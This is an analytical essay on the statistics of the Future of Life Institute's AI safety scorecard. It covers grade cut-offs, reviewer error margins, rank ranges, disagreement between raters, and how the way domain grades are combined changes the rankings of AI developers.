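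The finding that Los Angeles's restaurant grade cards reduced illness has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data in "New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading" (2019). A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They found the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The letter grades clearly changed inspection scores, but nobody has shown that they made diners in Los Angeles healthier.

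In "Fudging the Nudge" (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, which made the grade almost useless for choosing between them. In New York, inspectors add points for each violation, and 13 is the highest score that still earns an A. Scores there clustered at or just below 13.

FLI's scores show no sign of bunching so far. Of the 30 overall scores, six are at a cut-off or up to 0.05 above it, and six are up to 0.05 below one. Thirty scores are too few to rule out a small effect, but FLI's procedure makes it difficult to raise a score past a cut-off deliberately. Each reviewer gives separate domain grades and FLI averages them, so no single reviewer can easily tell which grade would make the difference. A regulator that attached consequences to a letter, for instance by buying only from companies with at least a C, should keep this procedure, because a single inspector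 who knew the running total would be under the same pressure as the inspectors in Los Angeles.

### Keeping small changes small

The simplest remedy is to print the score beside the letter. FLI already does this on its website and in its reports, and eWeek reported the top three scores. But Axios and the *Los Angeles Times* reported only letters, so publishing the scores doesn't ensure that news outlets will include them. FLI could make that easier by giving journalists a line to copy for each company, such as "OpenAI: 2.28 (C), down 0.03 from 2.31 (C+)", which would also show readers how little had changed.

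Cut-offs can still affect readers who see exact numbers, because people treat round numbers as cut-offs. Nicola Lacetera, Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor studied more than 22 million wholesale used-car sales in "Heuristic Thinking and Limited Attention in the Car Market" (2012). Prices dropped by roughly $150 to $200 at each 10,000-mile mark, so a car with 79,900 miles sold for noticeably more than one with 80,000. Buyers could see the exact mileage but paid too much attention to the first digit. Google DeepMind's score of 2.01 would probably look much worse if it were 1.99. A chart that shows each company as a point on a line would help, since readers can judge the distance between two points without reading any digits.

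Another remedy is to require a minimum change in the score before a letter grade changes. The FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, has such a rule. At each quarterly review, a company outside the index joins automatically only if it has risen to 90th place or higher, and a company inside must leave only if it has fallen to 111th or lower. Companies ranked around 100th therefore don't move in and out every few months.

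FLI could change a company's letter only if its score has crossed a cut-off and moved by at least 0.1 since the company received that letter. In July 2026, only OpenAI's grade would have been different under this rule, because it would have kept its C+. Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had all moved far enough to get new letters. A slow decline would still lower a company's letter before long. If OpenAI's score kept falling by 0.03 in each edition, from 2.28 to 2.25, 2.22 and 2.19, its total fall from 2.31 would exceed 0.1 when it reached 2.19, and OpenAI would get a C.

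Under the rule, however, a company's letter would depend on its past. OpenAI would have a C+ at 2.28, while a newcomer with 2.29 would get a C, so readers would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had scored higher. Although the rule would fix the problem with comparing letters over time, it would make FLI's letters less reliable for comparing companies.

A better compromise is to base the arrows on the minimum change and the letters on the existing cut-offs. OpenAI would get a C for its 2.28 but no downward arrow. Alibaba Cloud would get the downward arrow it now lacks, because its score fell by 0.11. The threshold of 0.1 is only an illustration, and FLI should base the real one on how much a company's score would vary if a different panel graded the same evidence.

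## How large a gap must be before it counts

If a second panel of equally qualified experts graded the same evidence, every company's score would be slightly different. FLI keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how different, but its reports contain enough information for a rough estimate.

### Where the errors come from

Reviewers grade the same lack of evidence differently depending on whether they treat it as a failing or as a clean record. When reviewers assessed governance in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reports, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

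The panel itself changes. It had six members in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and seven in July 2026.

FLI also changes what reviewers grade in each domain. In December 2025, it moved companies' lobbying on AI laws from the governance domain to the information sharing domain. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had lost marks for their lobbying, then rose in governance by 0.84, 0.80 and 0.43 points. Anthropic and xAI, which had gained credit for supporting safety laws, fell by 0.88 and 0.65. Other things had changed too, including OpenAI's legal structure, but all five scores changed in the direction expected from moving the lobbying indicator. Some of these changes cancel out in the overall score. Google DeepMind's gain, for example, was partly offset by a loss of 0.72 points in information sharing.

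Companies that withhold information cause a different type of error. In December, xAI had no public whistleblowing policy but described its internal one in FLI's survey, and its governance score was 1.20. It did not answer the next survey, and its grade fell to an F, though the policy may not have changed. A larger panel would average out the reviewers' disagreements but could not correct this error, because every reviewer would have the same incomplete information.

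### A rough margin

Assume that reviewers' grades for a company typically differ from their average by 0.7 points. For a company that averages a C, most grades would then lie between a D+ and a B-. Assume also that five reviewers grade each of the six domains and that their errors are independent.

1. The error in a domain score is typically 0.7 / √5, or about 0.31.
2. The overall score averages six domains, so its error is about 0.31 / √6, or 0.13. Statisticians call this the *standard error*.
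3. A change between two editions contains two such errors, which combine to 0.13 × √2, or about 0.18.
4. By convention, a difference stands out if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. That requires 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.35 points.

The 0.7 is a guess, and the change needed depends heavily on it. If reviewers differ by only 0.4 points, a change of 0.20 is enough to count, but if they differ by a full point, the change must be about 0.51.

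The assumption of five reviewers has better support. Each letter grade converts to a number with one decimal place, so the second decimal of an average can help show how many people graded. For example, OpenAI scored 1.77 for current harms in December 2025, which three grades adding up to 5.3 would produce but no set of four or five grades could. The domain scores in that edition suggest three to six reviewers per domain, and the standard error is still 0.13 when calculated with those numbers instead of five.

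The July 2025 edition looks much less reliable. The decimals in its scores suggest that only two or three reviewers graded most domains. All seven scores for information sharing are exact letter values, which would happen if one person graded that domain or if several agreed about every company. Having so few reviewers would raise the standard error to about 0.21, and a change between July and December 2025 would need to be about 0.5 to stand out.

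Of the eight companies in both of the latest editions, only xAI's and DeepSeek's scores changed by more than the margin of 0.35. OpenAI lost its C+ because its score fell by 0.03, which is less than a tenth of that margin.

### When leniency cancels out

Reviewers' errors are probably not independent, because some people are strict about everything. Suppose one of five reviewers takes half a point off every grade. All the companies score 0.1 lower, so the gaps between them stay the same. If a reviewer of average strictness takes over for the next edition, every company gains 0.1 without having improved. (The gaps do shrink a little at the bottom of the table, since even the strictest reviewer can't take half a point off an F.)

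The same disagreement of 0.7 points could consist of 0.5 points of general leniency, which a reviewer applies to every company and domain, and about 0.49 points that vary from grade to grade. (The two combine as squares, with 0.5² + 0.49² equal to about 0.7².) If the same five people grade all six domains, the grade-to-grade part averages out over 30 grades, but the leniency averages out over only five people.

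| Comparison | Gap that stands out |
|---|---|
| Two companies graded by the same panel | 0.25 |
| One company in two editions, with the same panel | 0.25 |
| One company in two editions, with one of five reviewers replaced | 0.37 |
| One company in two editions, with an entirely new panel | 0.67 |

A gap within one edition is therefore better evidence than an equally large change between editions. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI in July 2026 is well above the margin for two companies scored by the same panel. If one company's score had changed by 0.38 between editions, replacing one or two reviewers could explain it.

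Some biases don't cancel out even when companies are compared within the same edition. The panel scrutinized Anthropic's military work more closely than other companies', so a reviewer with strong views on the subject would have lowered Anthropic's grade but not the others'.

### DeepSeek's three scores

DeepSeek scored 0.37 in July 2025, 1.02 in December and 0.47 the following July. Both changes are larger than the simple margins of 0.5 and 0.35, so chance disagreement between reviewers probably doesn't explain them. But a statistical test can't show whether DeepSeek itself changed or something else did.

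| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 1.00 | F |
| Current harms | 0.85 | 1.67 | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 0 | 0.55 | F |
| Existential safety | 0 | 0 | F |
| Governance | 1.35 | 1.14 | F |
| Information sharing | 0 | 1.74 | D- |
| Overall | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

FLI evaluated the same DeepSeek model, R1, in both 2025 editions. DeepSeek had no safety framework in either edition, yet its score for safety frameworks went up. Nearly half of the rise in its overall score came from information sharing, where an average of about five people's grades seems to have replaced one reviewer's F.

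Some of the improvement was real. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) noted in December that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about extreme risks and that the company had helped to set Chinese safety standards. But FLI had also changed how it assessed Chinese companies. In July 2025, it had called its own method "rather Western-centric" and warned that this might lower Chinese companies' scores. For the December edition, it gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation and added two panel members, one of whom heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. It also dropped two tests of how well models withstand attacks, where DeepSeek had done especially badly.

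Z.ai, the only other Chinese company in both editions, rose by 0.50, while the five Western companies rose by 0.11 on average. This suggests that much of DeepSeek's rise came from the new treatment of Chinese companies. That treatment may well be fairer, but the increase it caused doesn't reflect an improvement in DeepSeek's safety.

The fall in July 2026 is harder to explain, because FLI kept the section on Chinese regulation and changed the indicators only in the current harms domain. It listed no progress by DeepSeek this time. The disagreement about how to read a company's silence may also have contributed, since DeepSeek has never answered the survey. If so, scores for secretive companies vary more than those for open ones, and a margin of 0.35 is too small for DeepSeek.

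DeepSeek's rank has been much steadier than its score. FLI has graded seven companies in all three editions, and DeepSeek came last among them every time. A journalist could safely report that it has stayed at the bottom of that group, but not that it improved in 2025 and then got worse.

### What makes a tier

The claim that the industry forms two clusters was reasonable in December 2025. The top three companies were within 0.59 points of one another, and fourth place was 0.91 behind third. The remaining five were all within 0.19 points, less than the 0.25 needed to tell two of them apart, so their order, from xAI in fourth to Alibaba Cloud in eighth, meant little.

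By July 2026, the top three companies spanned 0.65 points, from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, and the gap between Google DeepMind and fourth-place Meta had shrunk to 0.69. The five companies that had been tied now spanned 0.85. Anyone who still sees two clusters has to explain why a gap of 0.69 points separates two groups when a gap of 0.65 does not.

FLI's July report puts Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud together in the "next tier" and lists the three companies with failing grades separately. The scores don't support this division. Meta is 0.44 points above Z.ai, which is twice the gap between Alibaba Cloud and xAI, the companies on either side of the cut-off for an F. Judging by the gaps, Meta is on its own, and the five companies below it form a loose group without a clear break.

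A tier is worth announcing if the gap at its edge is larger than the margin of error and larger than the gaps between neighbours inside it. The gap below Google DeepMind passes both tests, because at 0.69 it is well above the 0.25 margin of error and above the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. It helps if another way of looking at the evidence shows the same line. In both of the latest editions, each of the top three companies beat every other company in all six domains, so no weighting of the domains could mix the two groups. This is better evidence for the line than the size of the gap, which shrank by a quarter in seven months.

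But the same evidence does not show that the top three are close to one another. Saying that three companies lead the rest, and that Anthropic leads the other two, describes the July results better than calling the three "the top tier". A clear gap is a difference of kind only if someone has a reason to treat the companies on either side of it differently.

### When raters disagree

FLI and AI Lab Watch both put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, with AI Lab Watch giving them about 20% and 5%. SaferAI, however, gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. According to Stelling and colleagues, the results differ because SaferAI grades only the commitments in published frameworks, while the other two also consider factors such as safety research and model cards. Meta's framework describes in detail how a catastrophe could happen and how the company will monitor its models after release, while Google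 DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Meta and Google DeepMind are effectively tied in SaferAI's ranking. If SaferAI's 65 criteria counted equally (they don't quite), raising one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, and three such changes would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. SaferAI's researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, but agreement reached that way is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between people who graded separately.

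Investors have the same problem with ratings of companies' environmental and social records. In "Aggregate Confusion" (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies and found that the correlations between their ratings averaged only 0.54. They separated three reasons for the disagreement:

- *Scope*: the agencies consider different things. One might include lobbying while another leaves it out.
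- *Measurement*: they measure the same thing differently. One might judge how a company treats its workers by how many resign, and another by how many sue.
- *Weights*: they agree on the facts but not on how much each one matters.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%.

Scope also matters when comparing AI scorecards. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A developer could come first on that index without a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. If the index and FLI rank developers differently, neither ranking is necessarily wrong.

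But scope can't fully explain the disagreement about Google DeepMind and Meta. FLI's domain on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's own indicators, so both assess much the same thing. Yet in December 2025, FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind 2.45 and Meta 1.62. FLI had earlier attributed its differences from SaferAI to the weights its reviewers chose, but the way each group measures is at least as likely a reason. SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process but, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, not whether the process is any good. FLI's reviewers can judge both. For example, they complained that Meta had set the trigger for its safeguards too high.

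Berg and his colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thinks well of a company overall tends to mark it up in every category. FLI's reviewers know which company they are grading, so a reviewer who admires Anthropic might be slightly generous to it in all six domains. Neither averaging the domains nor comparing Anthropic with another company would remove that error.

When two raters disagree because they differ in scope, it is best to use the one that covers the relevant question, since averaging their ratings gives a poor answer to both questions. When they measure the same thing and still disagree, the size of the disagreement is a rough estimate of the error. A cautious reader would conclude that Google DeepMind's safety framework may be better than Meta's, but that this depends on who is judging.

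### Ranges instead of ranks

These questions also arose with league tables of schools and hospitals. In "League Tables and Their Limitations" (1996), the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued that anyone who publishes such a ranking should also show how uncertain it is. The uncertainty is often so large that readers can identify a few institutions at the top and bottom but can't rank the rest.

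One solution is to publish a range of possible ranks for each company. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) presents software that calculates such ranges and applies it to PISA, the international comparison of school students. The basic method is to compare a company with each of the others and count how many are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. If four of the other eight companies are clearly better and two are clearly worse, the company ranks between fifth and seventh.

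Each comparison is another chance for a mistake. Nine companies form 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, nearly two pairs on average would appear to differ at the usual one-in-twenty standard. The margin therefore has to grow with the number of comparisons. With the same assumed errors as before, two companies must be 0.25 points apart to count as different if they are the only ones compared. Finding the range for one company takes eight comparisons and requires a gap of about 0.35. For all nine ranges to be right at once, the gap must be just over 0.40.

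| Company | Score, July 2026 | Possible ranks, one company at a time | Possible ranks, all companies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 5–7 | 5–8 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7–9 | 6–9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 7–9 | 7–9 |

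These ranges are based on invented errors, so they only illustrate the method. They still show which statements about the ranking are fragile. FLI reported that Mistral "scored dead last", but DeepSeek or xAI could easily have come last instead. Meta's fourth place is more secure.

A reader who only wants to know where Anthropic stands can use the column with the narrower ranges and conclude that it came first. Relying on the whole table requires the wider ranges, which leave open the possibility that OpenAI belongs at the top. Earlier editions make that less likely, since Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.54 points in July 2025 and by 0.36 in December. But many of the same people graded all three editions, so the earlier results are not fully independent evidence.

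The software can also show which companies might belong among the best few. Here, only the three top-ranked companies are candidates for the top three places, so a buyer who just wants one of FLI's three best performers can ignore the uncertainty about their order.

FLI could replace the invented errors with real ones, without revealing who gave which grade, by publishing for each domain the number of reviewers and the spread of their grades for each company. It could also calculate each company's change since the last edition using only the reviewers who graded both times, so that a new panel member's strictness would not look like a change in the company.

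## How combining indicators hides or exaggerates differences

Even if FLI's reviewers agreed on every grade, FLI would still have to turn six domain grades into one overall score. Meta, for example, has a C- for its safety framework and an F for existential safety. Anyone who gives Meta a single grade must decide how much the C- makes up for the F.

A score that combines several indicators is a *composite index*. The best-known ones rank countries and universities, and statisticians have criticized them for decades.

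### The steps of building an index

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission, recommends ten steps. Five of them matter most here.

1. *Choose the indicators.* The builders first define what they want to measure, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". FLI uses 37 indicators.
2. *Normalise.* They put the indicators on a common scale, so that nobody adds a number of research papers to a percentage. FLI's reviewers do this by judgment when they turn facts about a company into a letter.
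3. *Weight.* They decide how much each indicator counts. FLI lets reviewers decide this within a domain, and then counts the six domains equally.
4. *Aggregate.* They choose a formula for combining the indicators. FLI uses the ordinary average.
5. *Test sensitivity.* They repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices to see which results survive. FLI does not mention such a test in its account of the grading.

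Normalising can change the size of a gap before anyone has chosen a weight. A common method gives the worst company 0 and the best 1, and places the others proportionally in between. On FLI's list of safety publications, Anthropic has 46, Meta has 9 and several companies have none, so Anthropic would score 1 and Meta 0.20. If a tenth company with 460 publications joined the list, Anthropic would drop to 0.10 and Meta to 0.02. The gap between them would shrink from 0.80 to 0.08, although their publication counts had not changed.

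Equal weighting is also a choice, and the OECD handbook notes that it can mean different things. FLI has ten indicators for information sharing and four for existential safety. If the two domains have equal weight and a reviewer counts the indicators within each equally, an information sharing indicator contributes 1.7% of the overall score and an existential safety indicator contributes 4.2%. Counting all 37 indicators equally would give information sharing 27% of the total weight and existential safety 11%.

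A sensitivity test shows whether such choices matter. The handbook tries several weighting methods on an index of countries' technology. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights but second when experts set the weights by comparing the indicators in pairs.

One way to test FLI's index is to leave out each domain in turn and average the remaining letter grades as grade points. The top four companies keep their order every time. But without the current harms domain, xAI averages 0.54 and moves ahead of Alibaba Cloud (0.48) and Z.ai (0.34). Its rank below them in the full index depends on that domain, where it got an F and they both got a C-.

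### Why a weight is not an influence

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows that an indicator with twice the weight of another rarely has twice the effect on the result, although most readers assume it does. It gives the example of a hypothetical university dean who rates lecturers by a plain average of their scores for publications, teaching and administration.

Suppose the scores are unrelated, and those for publications have a variance of 7, while those for teaching and administration each have a variance of 1. Publications then account for seven-ninths (78%) of the variation in the average, and teaching and administration for one-ninth (11%) each. (The 2011 version of the paper gives 1.6% for each of these two, but its formula gives one-ninth.) The dean wanted the three to be equally important, but a lecturer's rating depends mostly on publications.

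Giving the scores the same spread does not solve the problem if some of them are correlated. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each alone can account for 66% of the variation in the average, and publications for only 23%. These percentages overlap, so they add up to more than 100. A lecturer who is good at teaching is usually good at administration too, and so benefits twice.

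Paruolo and colleagues found the same problem in real indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, income had three times the weight of school enrolment, but the two were almost equally influential because rich countries also tend to have high enrolment. They write that the weights in such cases are "little more than cosmetic". In an index of sustainability, two groups of indicators had the same weight, but one accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the result and the other for less than a tenth.

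FLI gives each domain a weight of one-sixth (16.7%). The table shows two measures of each domain's actual influence, calculated from the July 2026 letter grades.

| Domain | Share of the variation it contributes | Variation it could account for alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 18.9% | 89% |
| Current harms | 14.6% | 67% |
| Safety frameworks | 17.5% | 92% |
| Existential safety | 10.7% | 90% |
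| Governance | 19.8% | 94% |
| Information sharing | 18.5% | 98% |

Existential safety contributes the least to the differences between companies, because its grades run only from F to D+. Governance contributes nearly twice as much. Existential safety therefore does not necessarily account for one-sixth of Anthropic's lead.

The right-hand column shows how closely the domain grades are correlated. The information sharing grades alone predict nearly all the variation in the averages. Grades for current harms are the hardest to predict from the others, which is why leaving that domain out changed the ranking.

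### Indices without a theory

The economist Martin Ravallion questions whether the people who build such indices know what they are measuring. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) calls an index a "mashup index" if its makers have little or no theory to guide them and can choose the indicators and weights almost freely. Gross domestic product also combines very different things, but economic theory gives a reason to weight them by their prices.

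One of his examples is *Newsweek*'s 2010 ranking of the world's best countries. Finland came first, but it would fall to 17th if health got all the weight, and China would rise from 66th to 13th if "economic dynamism" did. It is hard to say which ranking is right, because *Newsweek* never made clear what it meant by "best."

"Safety" is a little less vague than "best", but FLI's domains still range from whistleblowing to the control of superintelligence, and no theory specifies how much each should count. Ravallion suggests that when an index is meant to predict something, its weights could come from outcomes. For instance, an index of business regulation could use the weights that best predict investment. This might eventually work for current harms, where there are lawsuits and incidents to study. It cannot yet work for existential safety, because the data would have to come from catastrophes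 that have not happened.

Even without a theory, one can check which trade-offs an index allows. Ravallion calculated how much income a country could lose for each added year of life expectancy without changing its Human Development Index. In the 2010 version, this was about 50 cents per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Members of the UN team objected that these figures are not the value of life, because their index does not measure all of human welfare. Ravallion replied that the index still implies these values, whatever else people care about.

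FLI's average also allows some odd trade-offs. A rise from a D to a C in information sharing cancels a fall from a C to a D in existential safety. A company could therefore make up for a worse plan for controlling superintelligence by publishing its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. For readers who would never accept that trade-off, the domain grades are a better guide than the overall score.

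### Three ways to combine grades

*Compensation* means letting a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another. An index's formula determines how much compensation it allows. The OECD handbook compares two imaginary countries, one with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with four scores of 6.

| Rule | Formula for *n* scores | 21, 1, 1, 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n | 6 | 6 |
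| Geometric mean | (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 2.14 | 6 |
| Minimum | the lowest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | 1 | 6 |

The arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, allows full compensation, so the two countries tie. The geometric mean allows some, but each further point on a high score adds less. The minimum allows none. (If the indicators have unequal weights that add up to 1, the arithmetic mean becomes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the geometric mean becomes x₁ to the power w₁, times x₂ to the power w₂, and so on.)

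The next table applies the three rules to the letter grades for each domain in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) July report. The arithmetic means are lower than FLI's own scores because FLI rounds the letter grades down.

| Developer | FLI's score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
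| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean barely changes the results for the leaders, whose grades are fairly even. The other six companies all score zero, because each has an F in at least one domain and an F counts as zero in the product. Meta, with one F, gets the same score as Mistral, which has five, even though Meta's arithmetic mean is about nine times Mistral's. A journalist could truthfully report that two-thirds of the industry scored zero, and readers would not learn about that difference.

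The arithmetic mean can hide just as much. A developer with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would average 3.33, a B+, which is better than any company has ever scored overall. Yet it would have no credible plan for controlling the most dangerous systems it hopes to build.

The formula also affects which grades a company has most reason to improve. If Anthropic raised its D+ in existential safety to a C-, or its B+ in information sharing to an A-, its arithmetic mean would rise by 0.07 either way. Its geometric mean would rise by 0.11 with the first change and 0.05 with the second. FLI considers existential safety the industry's weakest domain, so it might prefer the geometric mean if it could find a fair way to treat an F.

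### When one failure should decide the result

A rule that doesn't let a high score on one safeguard make up for a low score on another is right when each safeguard is useless without the others. A model's filters may block nearly every request for help with a weapon, but they offer no protection against a thief who can steal the model and remove them. If the filters have a 99% chance of holding and the company has no security, the chance that both hold is 0.99 × 0, which is zero, and improving the filters would not change that.

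Some safeguards back one another up. Suppose three independent checks each stop 90% of attacks, so that one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If the company drops one check, one in 100 gets through. The risk is ten times as high, which is a serious failing, but the two remaining checks still stop 99% of attacks, so a score of zero would be far too low.

In the ideal safety framework described by Stelling and colleagues, once a model reaches a certain level of risk, the company's safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the company should pause. A good audit committee can't make up for missing safeguards under that rule, but it can in SaferAI's overall percentages, because points for governance and safeguards count towards the same weighted average.

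Most of FLI's domains do not fit the rule. A secretive company can still protect its models well, so an F for information sharing should not reduce its overall score to zero. An F for existential safety is a stronger reason for a zero, at least for a company trying to build superintelligence. But a hospital choosing software for patient records would have little use for a zero that reflects only the lack of a plan for existential safety.

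The six zeros also depend on counting every F as zero, although an F covers any average below 0.7. Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 means its six domain scores add up to about 5.3. Its C-, D- and D contribute less than 4.3, so its three Fs must add up to at least about 1. Since each F is below 0.7, at least two of them must be above zero.

Meta's result shows how much this matters.

| Points for an F | Meta's arithmetic mean | Meta's geometric mean |
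|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 1.11 | 0.99 |

Counting an F as 0.01 instead of 0 raises Meta's geometric mean by more than half a point, though no reviewer could tell the two values apart. A geometric mean makes sense only if zero means that something is entirely absent, and an F does not necessarily mean that. Taking the lowest grade avoids this problem, because an F is the lowest grade whatever number is assigned to it. But this method ignores the other five grades, and it works only if an F is equally bad in every domain.

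The United Nations faced a similar choice when it replaced the arithmetic mean with a geometric one in the 2010 Human Development Index. The new formula was:

index = (life expectancy × education × income)^(1/3)

The UN's Human Development Index combines scores between 0 and 1 for health, education and income. In 2010, the UN replaced the arithmetic mean of the three scores with the geometric mean to make it harder for a country to compensate for poor health or education with a high income. Paruolo and colleagues found that the three scores had roughly equal influence on the new index, as the UN intended. They would have had roughly equal influence under the old formula too, so the reason for the change is to limit compensation.

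Zimbabwe shows the drawback. It was very poor, but its extreme result came from where the UN had set the zero of its income scale, at $163 a year, the lowest income on record. Zimbabwe's income was $176, so its income score was close to zero, and because the index multiplies its parts, that greatly lowered the overall score. Ravallion calculated that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of more than 150 years to catch up with the second-lowest country. On an alternative index that he prefers, which adds the parts, Zimbabwe rises from last place to twelfth from the bottom, largely because of its relatively good schooling.

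Meta would be in an even worse position than Zimbabwe if FLI switched to a geometric mean and still counted an F as zero. Even with an A+ in the other five domains, its overall score would be zero. Ravallion also mentions a proposal to judge each country by the lowest of its three scores. Applied to FLI's grades, that rule would also give Meta a zero, whatever its other grades.

### Rankings that no weights can reverse

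Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. One developer *dominates* another if it scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. Each term in its weighted average is then at least as large as the same term in the other developer's, so no choice of weights can give the other developer a higher average.

In 31 of the 36 possible pairs of companies, one company's letter grades are at least as high as the other's in every domain and higher in at least one. In 18 of those pairs, one company's grade is higher in every domain, so its underlying scores must be higher too. These 18 pairs match each of the top three companies with each of the other six, so no weighting of the domains could put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind.

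Dominance by letters is less reliable when some of the letters are equal. Alibaba Cloud dominates Z.ai by letters, but FLI's unrounded scores put Z.ai slightly ahead, so Z.ai must have done better in at least one domain where their letters match.

Anthropic's letter grades are also at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and higher in at least one. Both got a C+ for risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads in that domain, so giving it enough weight would put OpenAI first overall. If the other five domains shared the remaining weight equally, risk assessment would need more than half of the total.

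Alibaba Cloud has better grades than xAI for current harms and governance, but worse grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks, so neither dominates the other. A regulator that cares mainly about testing and written commitments might give risk assessment and safety frameworks a weight of 0.4 each and the other four domains 0.05 each.

- xAI scores 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.05 × (0 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) = 0.73.
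- Alibaba Cloud scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.05 × (1.7 + 0 + 0.7 + 1.0) = 0.45.

This reverses FLI's order, and much less extreme weights would also reverse it. On letter grades, xAI moves ahead of Alibaba Cloud once risk assessment and safety frameworks each get a little over 27% of the weight, if the other domains share the rest equally. A writer who says that Alibaba Cloud is safer than xAI should therefore say in which respects, whereas "Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta" needs no such qualification.

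Dominance does not show how large a difference is. A company that led by 0.01 in every domain would dominate its rival, but a gap that small could easily come from the reviewers' errors. Dominance also depends on which domains the index contains. If FLI added a domain for how easily outsiders can study a company's models, Mistral might well beat some of the leaders in it, and those leaders would no longer dominate Mistral.

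### A pass or fail beside a graded profile

A scorecard can show whether each company has a few essential safeguards and list its grade in each domain separately, instead of combining everything into one number. Readers can then see when a company with good grades lacks a safeguard, and they can still see how it did in each domain.

The table shows what this could look like, using two yes-or-no facts from the Future of Life Institute's report.

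| Developer | Published safety framework | Published whistleblowing policy | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | Yes | No | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
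| Z.ai | No | No | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | Yes | No | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | No | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

These two facts are easy to check, but they may not be the most important. FLI would need to choose the essential safeguards for a stated purpose, and it should include only those that no other safeguard or strength can replace. A regulator worried about stolen models might require a security audit, while a hospital might require protection for patients' data.

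A "yes" can mean very little, as when xAI gets one for a framework whose thresholds FLI's panel considered non-binding. A stricter test would require the framework to give a named person or body the power to stop a release. That test would still need a rule for cases where someone can overrule that body, as OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers. A "no" can also be too harsh. Google DeepMind and Meta have not published a whistleblowing policy, but unlike Mistral, they have either shared details with FLI or set up related channels.

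If the tests are very strict, every company may fail. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, on the flagship models it assessed. Nine fails on this test would not help a customer choose a company, but unlike nine zeros for "safety", they would give a legislator something specific to require.

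The table's greatest drawback is that it is hard to read. It has 72 entries, whereas FLI's ranking has only nine letter grades. The OECD handbook lists ease of interpretation as an advantage of composite indices over many separate indicators. Few newspapers would print the whole table, and some would probably calculate their own average, less carefully than FLI does.

FLI could reduce this drawback by writing one line for each company, such as "Meta: has a safety framework but no published whistleblowing policy; grades from F to C-". It could still print the overall score after the profile for readers who want to follow the trend.

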